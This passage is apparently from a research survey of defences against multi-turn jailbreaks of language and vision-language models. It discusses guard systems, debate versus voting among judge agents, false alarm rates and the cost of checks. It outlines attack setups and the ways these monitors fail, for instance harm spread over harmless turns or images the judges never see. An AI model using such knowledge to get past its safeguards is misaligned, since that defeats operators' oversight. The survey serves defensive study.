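FragGuard, from January 2026, defends against attacks over several turns without remembering any of them. Das, Jawad and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-turn Jailbreaking Attack in Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, built it to check only the answer that the protected VLM is about to give. The system cuts the answer into N pieces of fixed length and sends each piece to three language models: OpenAI's o1, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama 3 70B. If Dⱼ(Fₖ) is the score that judge j gives piece k, the final score is

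T = maxⱼ maxₖ Dⱼ(Fₖ), with j = 1, 2, 3 and k = 1 … N.

If T exceeds a threshold, the user receives a fixed refusal. A single high score from one judge on one piece is enough.

Das and colleagues tested this on the answers from the last turn of their attack conversations, which use images from MM-SafetyBench. Scoring the answers in pieces lowered the ASR from 91.5% to 1.0% for LLaVA 7B and from 77.3% to 8.1% for GPT-4o. When the same judges scored whole answers, the ASR fell to 4.4% for LLaVA 7B and 13.5% for GPT-4o. Most of the reduction therefore comes from checking the answer, and cutting it into pieces lowers the ASR by a further 3.4 and 5.4 points.

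A second experiment replaced o1 with the much smaller Mistral 7B and covered five protected models. All figures are percentages for the last turn.

| Protected model | ASR, no defence | ASR, whole answer | ASR, pieces | Refusals, whole answer | Refusals, pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 91.4 | 6.4 | 1.2 | 85.2 | 90.0 |
| LLaVA 13B | 16.5 | 6.4 | 4.4 | 10.2 | 13.5 |
| Qwen2 7B | 52.3 | 15.0 | 7.3 | 37.5 | 46.5 |
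| GPT-4o | 67.5 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 33.3 | 80.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 68.1 | 35.0 | 0.6 | 33.5 | 88.8 |

The 3.5% figure for GPT-4o is probably a misprint for 35%. The defence can lower the ASR only by turning answers into refusals, so a 33% refusal rate cannot have lowered it by 64 points. If the true figure is 35%, cutting answers into pieces made a very large difference for both closed models.

It also made the system block many answers that the graders had not counted as harmful. Without a defence, 68.1% of Gemini's answers counted as successful attacks, yet FragGuard refused 88.8% of the requests. It therefore refused at least 20.7% of the requests even though the original answers had not counted as successful attacks. That is about two thirds of all the answers that had not counted, and for GPT-4o the share is at least 40%. Some of these answers may have been mildly harmful, since an attack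 had to score 4 out of 5 to count. But when the judges scored Gemini's answers whole, they blocked almost none of them.

Das and colleagues treat a higher refusal rate as evidence of a stronger defence, but they tested the effect on ordinary use with only one harmless question about an image. The low ASR in the second experiment also slightly overstates FragGuard's effectiveness, because Mistral 7B was both a judge in FragGuard and one of the two graders.

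The maximum rule makes this strictness predictable. Suppose each check has a probability p of flagging harmless text, independently of the others. With N pieces and J judges, the probability that a harmless answer is blocked is

1 − (1 − p)^(N × J).

With four pieces, three judges and p = 1%, the chance of wrongly blocking a harmless answer is 1 − 0.99¹² = 11.4%. For an answer of 20 pieces it would be 45%, so a user who asks for a long explanation is less likely to get one. To keep the total at 1% for four pieces, each check could be wrong only about 0.08% of the time. Real judges share some mistakes, which would make the total lower than calculated here.

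Requiring two judges to flag the same piece would cut the 11.4% to about 0.12% under the same assumptions, but it would also miss harm that only one judge recognises. Das and colleagues did not test this rule.

The judges never discuss their scores, so none can point out that an alarming piece is a quotation or part of a warning. Aetheria's Loose Debater is meant to raise this kind of objection. Cutting the text can also make harmless advice look alarming, for example by separating the names of two cleaning products from the warning never to mix them.

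FragGuard's judges also see neither the picture nor the user's messages, so, like AutoDefense's agents, they can miss harm that depends on the picture. FragGuard works against conversations that end in an openly harmful answer, but its judges could not detect a harmful procedure that the model had given out in harmless parts over several answers.

### Agents that keep a record of the conversation

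In *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (August 2026), Li, Liu and colleagues describe a text-only system whose four agents keep a shared memory of the conversation. They released the code as CoopGuard.

- The Deferring Agent scores how suspicious the conversation is and can delay the reply or make it vague.
- The Tempting Agent writes a decoy, an answer that looks helpful but contains nothing dangerous.
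- The Forensic Agent reads the log and reports on the attacker's methods, such as repeated probing or a change of subject.
- The System Agent reads the others' output and chooses one of five actions: monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate.

After each turn, the System Agent adds the user's message, the chosen action, the reply and the latest forensic report to the record. It also adjusts the other agents' instructions for the next turn. The underlying models do not change, so everything the system learns during a conversation is in the record and the instructions.

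The Deferring Agent's score shows how earlier turns count. With f(xₖ) for the suspicion that message k raises, the score at turn t is

Sₜ = σ(Σₖ λᵗ⁻ᵏ f(xₖ)), summed over k = 1 … t,

where σ squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1 and λ, a number below 1, makes older messages count less. If λ is 0.8 and five messages in a row each contribute 0.3, the sum reaches 1.0. Several mildly suspicious messages can thus weigh as much as one that is openly suspicious. A patient user with a series of odd but innocent questions would build up the same total.

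Li and colleagues expressly set aside harm that builds up from harmless turns and did not test the system on it. Every message in their test set, EMRA, is a complete jailbreak attempt. The set has 5,200 messages, with each of 100 harmful requests appearing in its original form, in a rephrased form and in 50 jailbreak templates. Memory helps by revealing that the same person keeps trying, but a guard without memory could in principle catch every message.

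The next table compares CoopGuard's ASR on these conversations with those of the two strongest of the five other defences. Self-Reminder adds a safety reminder to the model's instructions, and GoalPriority tells the model to put safety before helpfulness.

| Defence | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Reminder | 4.8% | 4.8% | 6.8% |
| GoalPriority | 3.0% | 2.8% | 7.0% |
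| CoopGuard | 1.1% | 2.6% | 6.0% |

CoopGuard was clearly better on GPT-5, but on the other two models its lead over the best simple instruction was less than a point. On rephrased requests to DeepSeek-V3, Self-Reminder did better than CoopGuard, with 7.9% against 13.8%. Li and colleagues report an average reduction of 69%, but that average includes much weaker defences. CoopGuard's four agents all ran on GPT-5, even when protecting another model.

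The results of the longer test are more favourable to defences with memory. In conversations of 5, 10, 15 and 20 turns, CoopGuard kept the attack success rate below 2%, while the rate rose with conversation length for two defences that add protective text to the prompt and keep no record of the conversation.

On an equal mix of attacks and harmless messages, CoopGuard caught 98% of the attacks and wrongly flagged 9% of the harmless messages. A false alarm may harm the user more here than in other systems, because about a third of CoopGuard's replies to attacks were decoys, and an innocent person who received one might not realise that the answer was deliberately useless. In a test of ordinary conversation, average quality fell from 8.4 to 7.8 out of 10 for GPT-5 and from 9.3 to 7.7 for DeepSeek-V3. Li and colleagues call this loss marginal, but DeepSeek-V3's drop is hard to describe that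 way. The agents also add 1.2 to 1.5 seconds to each turn, which Li and colleagues regard as part of the defence because it slows attackers.

Results improved as Li and colleagues added agents to the Tempting Agent, and the full team did best, especially in later turns. But the System Agent maintains the record and the Forensic Agent analyses the log, so adding either one also adds memory. They would have needed to test a single agent with the same record to separate the effect of more agents from the effect of memory.

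### LLaVAShield, one model trained on whole conversations

Both systems judge only text. In *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test of conversations about images, Claude Opus 4.5 and Llama 3.2 90B responded more cautiously when they saw the image than when they read a description of the same cues. This is only indirect evidence that guards need the images too, because the models were answering users rather than judging conversations.

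LLaVAShield, presented at CVPR 2026, reads the images and text of the whole conversation. Huang, Peng and colleagues (2025) built it by fine-tuning LLaVA-OneVision, an open VLM with 7 billion parameters, for about three hours on eight GPUs. Its input is an instruction, the rules in force and the conversation, with images numbered so that the model can match each one to its turn. The model rates the user and the assistant separately as safe or unsafe, names any rules each has broken and explains why.

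The training dataset, MMDS, contains 4,484 conversations. The risks fall into eight dimensions: violence, hate and harassment, sexual content, self-harm, illegal activities, deception and misinformation, privacy violation, and malicious disruption such as spam or malware. These divide into 60 subdimensions. Privacy violation, for instance, includes surveillance and piecing together facts to identify someone.

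Huang and colleagues had a model write 348 harmful aims across these categories, found matching images, and used an automated attacker to produce 756 unsafe conversations with GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL-72B. Three safety analysts labelled each conversation, and the majority label was used. Another 2,000 conversations, all safe, came from an existing collection of ordinary exchanges about images. The remaining 1,728 are altered copies. In some, a model rewrote the unsafe answers as safe ones. In others, the researchers removed the rule that the conversation broke from the list and changed the label to safe, which teaches the guard to apply only the rules it is given.

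The test set has 330 conversations, in which 170 users and 129 assistants are unsafe. The table gives recall and F1 in percent.

| Model | Recall, user | F1, user | Recall, assistant | F1, assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision 7B, before training | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 7.7 | 14.2 | 17.1 | 28.2 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | – | – | 23.3 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.7 | 61.5 | 41.1 | 57.9 |
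| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47.1 | 64.0 | 48.8 | 65.6 |
| GPT-5 mini | 60.6 | 75.5 | 64.3 | 77.9 |
| LLaVAShield | 91.8 | 95.7 | 87.6 | 92.2 |

The general models received the same conversation, images and rules as LLaVAShield, but GPT-5 mini still missed 39% of the unsafe users, so access to the whole history was not enough. Training made the difference, since the same 7B model found almost nothing before that training.

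The two existing guards were at a disadvantage. According to the supplement to *LLaVAShield*, Llama Guard 4 classifies only the last speaker's turn, and OpenAI's service received the assistant's text without the images or the user's messages.

The harmless conversations in this test were too easy to classify to give a useful measure of false alarms. Of the twelve other models rated on the user side, ten flagged no safe users and two flagged one each. Safe and unsafe conversations also come from different sources, so a trained model may have partly learned to recognise the automated attacker's style. The 756 unsafe conversations share 348 aims, so unless Huang and colleagues split the training and test data by aim, some test conversations pursue an aim that also appears in training.

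Results on other data support this concern. On VLGuard, a set of single requests with images, LLaVAShield had an F1 of 90.5 and GPT-5 mini 86.4. But the published precision, recall and accuracy imply that LLaVAShield flagged about 35% of the harmless requests, compared with 2% for GPT-5 mini. In *SingGuard* (2026), Ant Group retested LLaVAShield and reported F1 scores of 99 for users and 97 for assistants on MMDS, which resembles LLaVAShield's training data, but only 59 on SPA-VL and 64 on BeaverTails-V, another multimodal safety set.

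LLaVAShield handled changes to its rules better than GPT-5 mini. Huang and colleagues took 50 conversations that both models had flagged and removed the rules they had broken from the list. LLaVAShield then flagged none of the conversations, while GPT-5 mini still flagged 30% of the users and 34% of the assistants. The written explanations hardly affected accuracy, since without them F1 fell by 0.6 points for users and rose by 1.7 for assistants.

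Huang and colleagues also measured how much the images contributed to harmful answers. When they removed the images from the attack conversations and collected new answers, the number rated 4 or 5 out of 5 for harm fell from 652 to 411.

### Separating memory from the number of agents

The most direct test of memory comes from a text-only defence by Ma, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *THRD*. It uses separate model calls to rate the current message from 1 to 5, judge the conversation so far, and decide whether the last answer could help an attacker. A formula combines them:

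F = R + (1 − (R − 1)/4) × √(αh² + βa²).

R is the rating of the current message. h and a are positive if the previous turn's checks found the history or the answer suspicious, respectively, and zero otherwise. History counts fully when the current message looks harmless (R = 1) and not at all when it is openly harmful (R = 5). THRD refuses if F exceeds 3.5 and adds a penalty if the score has kept rising.

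Ma and colleagues removed one part at a time while an automated attacker, X-Teaming, pursued harmful goals with Llama 3 8B.

| Version | ASR |
|---|---|
| No defence | 86.7% |
| Current message only | 33.3% |
| No check of the history | 26.1% |
| No check of the current message | 25.4% |
| No check of the answer | 17.1% |
| No lasting refusal | 5.2% |
| Full system | 1.6% |

Checking the current message alone stopped more than half of the attacks, and the two checks that look back at earlier messages stopped nearly all the rest. The table may overstate each part's value somewhat, because removing a term from the formula lowers the total score and makes a refusal less likely.

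"Lasting refusal" means that once THRD has refused a message, it refuses every later message in the conversation. The system only has to store whether it has already refused, and the rule reduced the ASR from 5.2% to 1.6%. But a single false alarm also blocks the rest of the conversation. If the system wrongly refused 1% of harmless messages, independently of each other, 18% of harmless conversations would be blocked by the twentieth turn. Ma and colleagues measured over-refusal only on single questions, where the rule has no effect.

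How much memory helps depends on the attack. Against X-Teaming, Qwen2.5 7B had an ASR between 64% and 86% with two older defences that check each turn separately, compared with at most 4% with THRD. Against Tempest, another automated attacker, the same two defences kept the ASR at 5% or less. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the order of the earlier turns, the ASR rose by about half a percentage point. They ran this test only against Tempest, where history mattered little, so the value of remembering the order remains uncertain.

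Evidence that several agents help is much weaker. THRD's checks take 15 to 22 seconds per turn, mostly to read the history. Ma and colleagues suggest merging that check with the one for the current message, but they did not test whether a single call would do as well. FragGuard's experiments compare whole answers with pieces, but they do not compare three judges with one. GPT-4o mini and Qwen3Guard each did very well on text conversations with a single call and the full transcript, and LLaVAShield did the same on its own kind of multimodal conversation after training. None of these studies compared one agent with several on the same record of the same conversations, so any benefit from the number of agents is still unmeasured.

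## Whether several agents beat one model given the same resources

A fair test gives a group of agents and a single agent the same underlying model, information and number of tokens, so that they differ only in how the work is arranged. The single agent can spend its tokens on one long piece of reasoning or on several separate verdicts followed by a vote. If a debate between agents beats both, the discussion itself probably helped, but if it beats only one short call to the model, the reason may be the extra computation.

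Equal tokens can mean equal tokens written or equal tokens processed, and these differ in a debate because the agents reread each other's arguments in every round. Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared three agents debating for three rounds with nine separate answers from the same model. Both setups generated about the same amount of text, but the debate processed 3.4 times as many tokens in total. A comparison of detectors should also match their false positive rates, since adding agents often just makes a system stricter or more lenient.

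The table shows what each study held fixed when it compared the full system with its closest single-agent version.

| System | Single-agent version | Same model | Same information | Same tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDefense | One agent does all three steps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Multi-Agent Judge | Same process without the debate | Yes | Yes | No |
| PRISM | One agent with the user's profile | Yes | Yes | No |
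| Debate with Images | One judge | Yes | Yes, if nobody marks the image | No |
| MV-Debate | One debater's model alone | Partly | Yes | No |
| Aetheria | Arbiter alone | Partly | Unclear | No |
| ContextAware | GPT-4o alone | Yes | No | No |
| CoopGuard | Tempting Agent alone | Yes | No | No |
| Agentic Moderation | None | – | – | – |
| FragGuard | None | – | – | – |

No study gave the single agent as many tokens as the group, which favours the group. If the group still only matches the single agent, as in much of the AutoDefense experiment, the way its agents are organised probably adds little. A clear win for the group, such as the Multi-Agent Judge's, is harder to interpret because a simple vote might have produced some of the same gain.

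### How votes reduce errors

Suppose three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896, or 89.6%.

With five such judges the figure is 94.2%, and with seven it is 96.7%.

Copies of one model do not make independent mistakes. Suppose a shared bias makes all three judges give the same answer in 70% of cases. In those cases the vote is no better than one judge, so the majority is right

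0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.896 = 0.829, or 82.9% of the time.

Adding more judges with the same bias cannot raise this above 86%, because they remain wrong together in 14% of cases.

*SLMJury* expresses the same limit as a formula. If each of K judges has an error rate ε, and the errors of any two judges have an average correlation ρ, the variance of the share of judges that are wrong is

ε(1 − ε) × [1 + (K − 1)ρ] / K.

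Three independent judges reduce the variance to a third of a single judge's, but three judges with a correlation of 0.7, as in the example, reduce it only to four fifths.

The paper also compared juries of models with single judges at deciding whether answers to maths, science and general questions were correct. It tried all ten possible juries of three from the five best small models. The best jury was right 89.61% of the time and the best single judge 89.55%, a difference well within chance. That jury combined models from two companies, so using different models does not guarantee different mistakes.

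A vote can also make a detector worse. If a judge notices the police cordon in Cui and colleagues' example only 40% of the time, a majority of three independent judges notices it 35% of the time. Treating one alarm as enough, as FragGuard does, would raise this to 78% but multiply false alarms. In a debate, an agent that noticed the cordon can point it out, and the others can look again. This is a good reason to expect discussion to help with implicit risk, but only if the others can recognise that the agent is right.

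### Debate against voting in controlled studies

Most controlled comparisons of debate and voting use text questions with known answers. In *Debate or Vote*, by Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), five copies of a model answered questions from seven test sets, on subjects including arithmetic, medicine, logic and common sense. The paper compares a majority vote taken before any discussion with the result after two, three or five rounds of debate. Ferreira and colleagues tested 23 open models on four tasks of this kind, with the same number of generated answers for debate and voting. The table gives average accuracy. The debate figure for Choi and colleagues comes from the best of nine setups.

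| Test | One answer | Debate | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |
| Ferreira and colleagues, 23 models | 80.4% | 84.4% | 84.8% |

Debate beat a single answer in all three rows, but voting did at least as well as debate. In the first two rows, voting also needed far less computation because it used only the agents' answers from before the debate.

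With Qwen, voting's lead over debate comes entirely from arithmetic, where voting was right 99% of the time and debate 76%. Over the other six test sets, debate averaged 73.4% and voting 73.2%. With Llama, voting still led by about two points when arithmetic was excluded. The task closest to moderation was choosing the better of two chatbot answers, but every method scored between 44% and 54% on it, so the results show little about judging harm.

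*If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025), later retitled *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, helps to explain why earlier papers were more positive. The researchers tested five debate methods with four models on nine test sets. With GPT-4o mini, debate beat a single model that answered directly in 34 of 45 comparisons. But when they told the single model to think step by step, no debate method was significantly better than it in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and test set. Voting over several step-by-step answers did even better in most cases.

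The same budget can instead be spent on one longer chain of reasoning. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave a single agent and several kinds of multi-agent system the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. The single agent was best, or statistically tied for best, at every budget except the smallest, which was too low for useful reasoning. At 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39% and debate averaged 38%.

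Equal budgets were hard to enforce with Google's Gemini models. A single call tended to produce less visible reasoning than its budget allowed, while a group's several calls produced more. On one set of questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 66% with debate and 60% as a single agent, but debate may have scored higher only because it used more of the reasoning budget.

Tran and Kiela also offer a theoretical argument based on the principle that agents' messages cannot hold more information about the answer than the material they came from. The same principle limits Aetheria's debate to what the picture description contains. The argument applies to an arbiter that reads only the agents' messages, but it does not show that anything is lost when every agent and the arbiter also receive the original input. It also assumes that the single agent uses all its material well. Tran and Kiela expect groups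 to perform as well as the single agent when the material is too long or noisy for it to use well, which could matter for long conversations with many images.

The evidence does not all favour the simpler method. In the matched-budget experiments of *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), debate slightly outperformed voting on average, with many gains and losses cancelling out. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) cites several equal-budget studies that favour voting or a single agent, and one with the opposite result, in which each agent had its own context instead of a shared one. A technical problem can also make debate look worse than it is. Ferreira and colleagues found that some transcripts had exceeded the models' input limit and the software gave no warning. Correcting this eliminated debate's 1.8-point deficit against voting.

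### Why discussion may not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a simple model of debate. Each agent keeps a count for each possible answer, and its belief p in the correct answer is that answer's share of the total. The agent picks an answer at random, with probabilities equal to these shares. It then reads the group's answers and, for each one, adds one to that answer's count.

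Suppose an agent has three of its five counts on the correct verdict, so p is 0.6. It reads five answers from agents with the same belief, and on average three of these are correct. Its new belief is then (3 + 3) / (5 + 5), which is still 0.6. In general, if an agent with A counts reads n answers, its expected new belief is

(A × p + n × p) / (A + n) = p.

Some debates move towards the truth and others away from it, but on average the agents become neither more nor less accurate. Their accuracy is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. In the experiments, average accuracy was indeed nearly the same from round to round.

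Discussion can reduce the benefit of a vote, because a vote works best when agents make different mistakes. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. If they talk until they all agree, without becoming more accurate individually, the group is right only 60% of the time. Real agents may do better, since they often move towards the answer most of them gave at first.

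The argument assumes that each agent holds, on average, the same belief as the agents it reads, that it gives every answer equal weight however good the reasoning, and that the discussion brings in no new evidence.

The second assumption is the easiest to change in an experiment. Choi and colleagues ran a version in which any agent that gave the correct answer kept it for the rest of the debate. With Qwen and five rounds, average accuracy rose from about 71% to 83%, well above a plain vote. The correct answer is unknown in a working system, so they also tried having agents keep or adopt the majority's answer. With two rounds, this raised accuracy from 73.3% to 76.3%, still just below the 76.9% of a plain vote.

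Other changes could give debate a positive effect. According to *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026), accuracy should rise on average if agents give more weight to confident answers, provided that more confident answers are more likely to be right. More varied first answers improve the starting point but do not change what the discussion adds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains agents to criticise what they read, which helps if their criticism is usually correct. MV-Debate's best-argument rule could work similarly if its judge picks correct arguments more often than chance.

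### When one good argument can outweigh a majority

Hu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection*, model agents that weigh what the others wrote instead of counting their verdicts. Each agent considers several interpretations θ of the task x. After reading the answers z₁ … zₙ, it updates its belief in each interpretation by Bayes' rule:

P(θ | x, z₁ … zₙ) ∝ P(θ) × P(x | θ) × ∏ⱼ P(zⱼ | θ).

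Suppose four agents look at the police cordon, and the harmless and harmful interpretations start out equally likely. Three agents describe a motivational picture, and each description is twice as likely under the harmless interpretation, so together they favour that interpretation by 8 to 1. The fourth reports police tape across the street, which is 20 times as likely under the harmful interpretation. The combined odds are 20 to 8 in favour of harm, a probability of 71%, although a vote would have been three to one for "harmless".

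Hu and colleagues prove that debate beats an initial majority vote under assumptions of this kind. At least one agent must start with an answer that fits the true interpretation better than any other, so the proof doesn't cover cases where no agent notices the cordon. The answers must also be independent once the interpretation is fixed, which Hu and colleagues admit may fail if agents copy each other or share strong biases. The proof also doesn't rule out agents being persuaded by a mistake. If the fourth agent had imagined the tape, its report would have swayed the others just as much. In *Amplified Vulnerabilities*, Qi, Zou and colleagues (2025) found that debating systems are also easier to jailbreak than single agents.

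The experiments are more relevant to moderation than most because the agents judged answers and two of the six test sets included images. With seven agents, debate scored higher than a vote in 15 of 22 comparisons, lower in 6 and the same in 1. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored higher with debate on all six sets, by 0.8 to 4.1 points. On the two sets with images, its accuracy rose from 68.0% to 69.3% and from 83.5% to 85.7%, but these gains are smaller than the reported standard errors of about 3 and 6 points. The debates could also run for up to ten rounds while the vote used one, so the two methods did not have equal budgets.

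By the second round on one test set, the seven agents were all correct or all incorrect in most cases. Debating agents do not always converge like this. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had models debate political and social questions with no correct answer. Their final choice matched their first in more than 92% of comparisons, but their instructions had a large effect on what they said. Agents told to be friendly reported strong agreement in 71% to 96% of replies, and those told to be hostile did so in 10% to 19%. When a strict and a lenient agent disagree about an image, the disagreement may therefore reflect their instructions more than the image, though their arguments can still be useful to an arbiter.

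The two theories are compatible, as Yoa, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate*, point out. Discussion is neutral among similar agents that only exchange verdicts, and it can help when one of them has a clearly better answer. In their system, a leader answers alone and consults one other agent at a time if its own token probabilities show uncertainty. Under their assumptions, the gain in accuracy is at least

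P(uncertain) × ρ × δ,

where ρ is the chance that a consulted agent has a good answer and δ is how much seeing it helps. If the leader is uncertain in 20% of cases, ρ is 0.5 and δ is 30 percentage points, the guaranteed gain is 3 points. A leader that confidently overlooks a hazard never asks for help, so this method depends on uncertainty being a good sign of error.

### Different models, roles and evidence

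The most common proposal for making debate worthwhile is to use different models. Zhang, Cui and colleagues let each call in a debate use either GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.1 70B, chosen at random. With the simplest debate method, the mix averaged 76.7% accuracy, compared with 74.3% when GPT-4o mini filled every role and 69.9% when Llama did. But on the seven test sets where they could also use voting, the mixed debate did no better than a simple vote over GPT-4o mini's own answers, averaging 80.0% against 80.4%.

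In the more direct comparison, Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and tested each team's debate against a vote over nine answers from the same three models. The votes were slightly more accurate, averaging 89.4% compared with 88.4% for the debates. The mixed teams overturned 64% of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 43% for teams of identical agents.

In this study, giving copies of the same small model different personalities made them less accurate. Three nearly identical personas reduced accuracy by four to seven points on three of the tasks, and very different ones recovered only part of the loss. These personas were deliberately odd, such as a Zen master who speaks in riddles. MV-Debate's roles tell each agent which part of a post to examine, so this result is weak evidence against them.

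New evidence is a better reason to expect an improvement. Qian reports that Kenton and colleagues (2024) found debate beat direct answering when the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), human judges who read a debate were right 86% to 92% of the time, and always more often than those who heard from only one adviser. Combining several judges' verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%, so debate and voting can work together.

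A judge in an image-moderation system usually has access to the picture, so there may be no such gap in information. Tools can provide new evidence instead, as when Debate with Images enlarges part of a picture or MAD-Sherlock searches the web. But a single agent can use the same tools, and should have them in a fair test. The case for debate then depends on whether disagreement leads agents to check details that a single agent would not think to check. None of the studies in the table tested this with equal tools and tokens.

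### Refusals that the guard did not cause

These comparisons are also hard to interpret when the protected model has a low ASR without a guard, because it might have refused the attacks that the guard blocks. If the model already refuses 95 of 100 attacks, even a perfect detector can lower the ASR by only five percentage points, so a debate and a single judge will look almost equally good.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *0%, 45%, or 99%*, published in August, measured who produced each refusal. Their guard sat in front of a VLM and returned a fixed message whenever it blocked a request, so the model never answered that request. With G for the number of these messages and M for the number of refusals the model wrote itself, the guard's share is

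G / (G + M).

They used one text-only guard, two open VLMs and 100 harmful requests for each condition. The guard's share depended almost entirely on what it could read:

| What the guard received | Guard's share of refusals |
|---|---|
| Neutral text, with the harmful request in the image | 0% |
| The attacker's disguised text | 41–45% |
| The plain request behind the disguise | 99% |

In a working service, the guard would not have the original, undisguised request. In an evaluation, it could receive that request by accident, because test sets often store it beside the disguised version. A fair comparison between one agent and several therefore requires checking that neither setup receives the original request.

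In another test with the harmful request in the image, a pipeline with a text-only guard refused 91 of 100 requests, and one with GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, refused all 100. The text-only guard itself blocked none of the requests, while GuardReasoner-VL blocked 99. The pipelines differed more when the protected model refused less often. With such a model, 60% of the attacks succeeded without a guard, 59% and 61% with the two text-only guards, and 2% with GuardReasoner-VL.

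The number of requests the guard blocked overstates how many successful attacks it prevented. In one condition with disguised text, the guard blocked 28 of 100 requests, but successful attacks fell only from 57 to 48, so about 19 of the blocked requests would probably have failed anyway. Across the four combinations of model and disguise, the guard blocked 28 to 30 requests and prevented roughly 9 to 20 successful attacks. Measuring the guard's effect requires running the same requests without it.

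The calculation works for any detector, with one agent or several, that replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, but not for Agentic Moderation, where Shield only gives guidance and the protected model writes every refusal. Researchers would instead have to send the same requests with and without the guidance and compare each pair of answers. To find out whether several agents detect attacks better than one, they would also need to record each arrangement's verdicts before the protected model responds.

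## False alarms, cost and delay in a working service

Test sets for detectors contain a much higher share of attacks than most services receive, so a detector that does well on a benchmark can produce mostly false alarms in use. A debate between agents also takes longer and needs more computation than a single guard, so an operator has to decide which requests to send to one.

### What a benchmark score means when attacks are rare

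Let π be the share of requests that are harmful, r the recall and f the false positive rate. Then

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

On image-text pairs, 43% of which are harmful, Aetheria has a precision of 0.83 and a recall of 0.85, which implies a false positive rate of about 13%. If a service received a million requests, 1,000 of them attacks, then at the same rates Aetheria would catch 850 attacks and raise about 130,000 false alarms, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct.

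The next table keeps the recall at 0.85 and varies the false positive rate.

| False positive rate | False alarms per million requests | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | 132,000 | 0.6% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 46% |
| 0.05% | 500 | 63% |

Aetheria's false positive rate should be lower than 13% on ordinary traffic, because He and colleagues deliberately chose harmless items that are hard to classify, and most people ask about much less alarming pictures. They did not measure how much lower. An operator should ask for the false positive rate on ordinary traffic before buying or building such a system.

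The false positive rates of other agent systems give some reason for caution. CoopGuard's rate of 9% would mean about 90,000 false alarms per million requests, and GuardrailAgent's 1.6% would mean 16,000, compared with 1,000 for Llama Guard 4.

Most research test sets are also too small to measure false-alarm rates as low as a working service needs. If a detector raises no false alarms on n harmless items, its true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Aetheria's benchmark has about 730 harmless pairs, so even a perfect result would only show that the rate is below about 0.4%. Showing that it is below 0.05% would take at least 6,000 harmless items.

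In Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) first set the thresholds of most of their detectors so that each refused 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. They then compared how many attacks got through.

### What each check costs

He et al. profiled Aetheria on 50 items. Each item took 6.88 seconds and 11,710 tokens on average, with five calls to GPT-4o mini and one to GPT-4o. The 6.88 seconds excludes the time spent describing the picture.

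That exclusion may hide much of the delay. In the test of different numbers of rounds, a second round added two model calls but increased the total running time by only 7.6%, from 10 minutes 15 seconds to 11 minutes 2 seconds for 1,286 pairs. He and colleagues point out that work with images usually includes a VLM call that takes a lot of computation, and if that call accounted for most of the running time, an extra round of text would make little difference to it. The running times average about half a second per pair, so the system must have processed many pairs at once. Parallel processing reduces the time requests spend in the queue, but each user still has to wait for the whole debate to finish.

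Here are the published times for several detectors. The researchers used different hardware and inputs, so only large differences mean anything.

| Detector | What it does | Time per check |
|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, on an image | Reads internal vectors and writes nothing | 0.5–2 s |
| FlowGuard | Makes three queries and reads the first output token of each | 1.3 s |
| Llama Guard 4 | Writes a label | 2.3 s |
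| AutoDefense, one agent | Analyses a text answer in one call | 2.8 s |
| Aetheria | Debates for two rounds, excluding the image description | 6.9 s |
| AutoDefense, three agents | Analyse a text answer in turn | 7.0 s |
| THRD | Checks the message, history and last answer | 15–22 s |

Token counts are harder to compare. GuardReasoner-Omni, the reasoning guard from Zhu and colleagues, writes about 177 tokens per item, but that figure excludes the image, request and rules it reads. Aetheria's 11,710 appears to include the text its agents read, much of it several times. If the guard reads 2,000 tokens per item, its total is less than a fifth of Aetheria's. It also has at most 7 billion parameters, so each token probably costs less than a GPT-4o token.

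The detectors that need the least computation reuse work the protected model has already done. A linear probe multiplies the model's internal vectors by learned weights and adds up the result. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a separate 4-billion-parameter guard model would need about 8 billion, or roughly 21,000 times as many.

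### Sending only doubtful cases to the agents

A cheap guard can read every request and pass only the doubtful ones to the agents. If the guard costs c₁ per request, the agents cost c₂, and the guard passes on a share e, the average cost is

c₁ + e × c₂.

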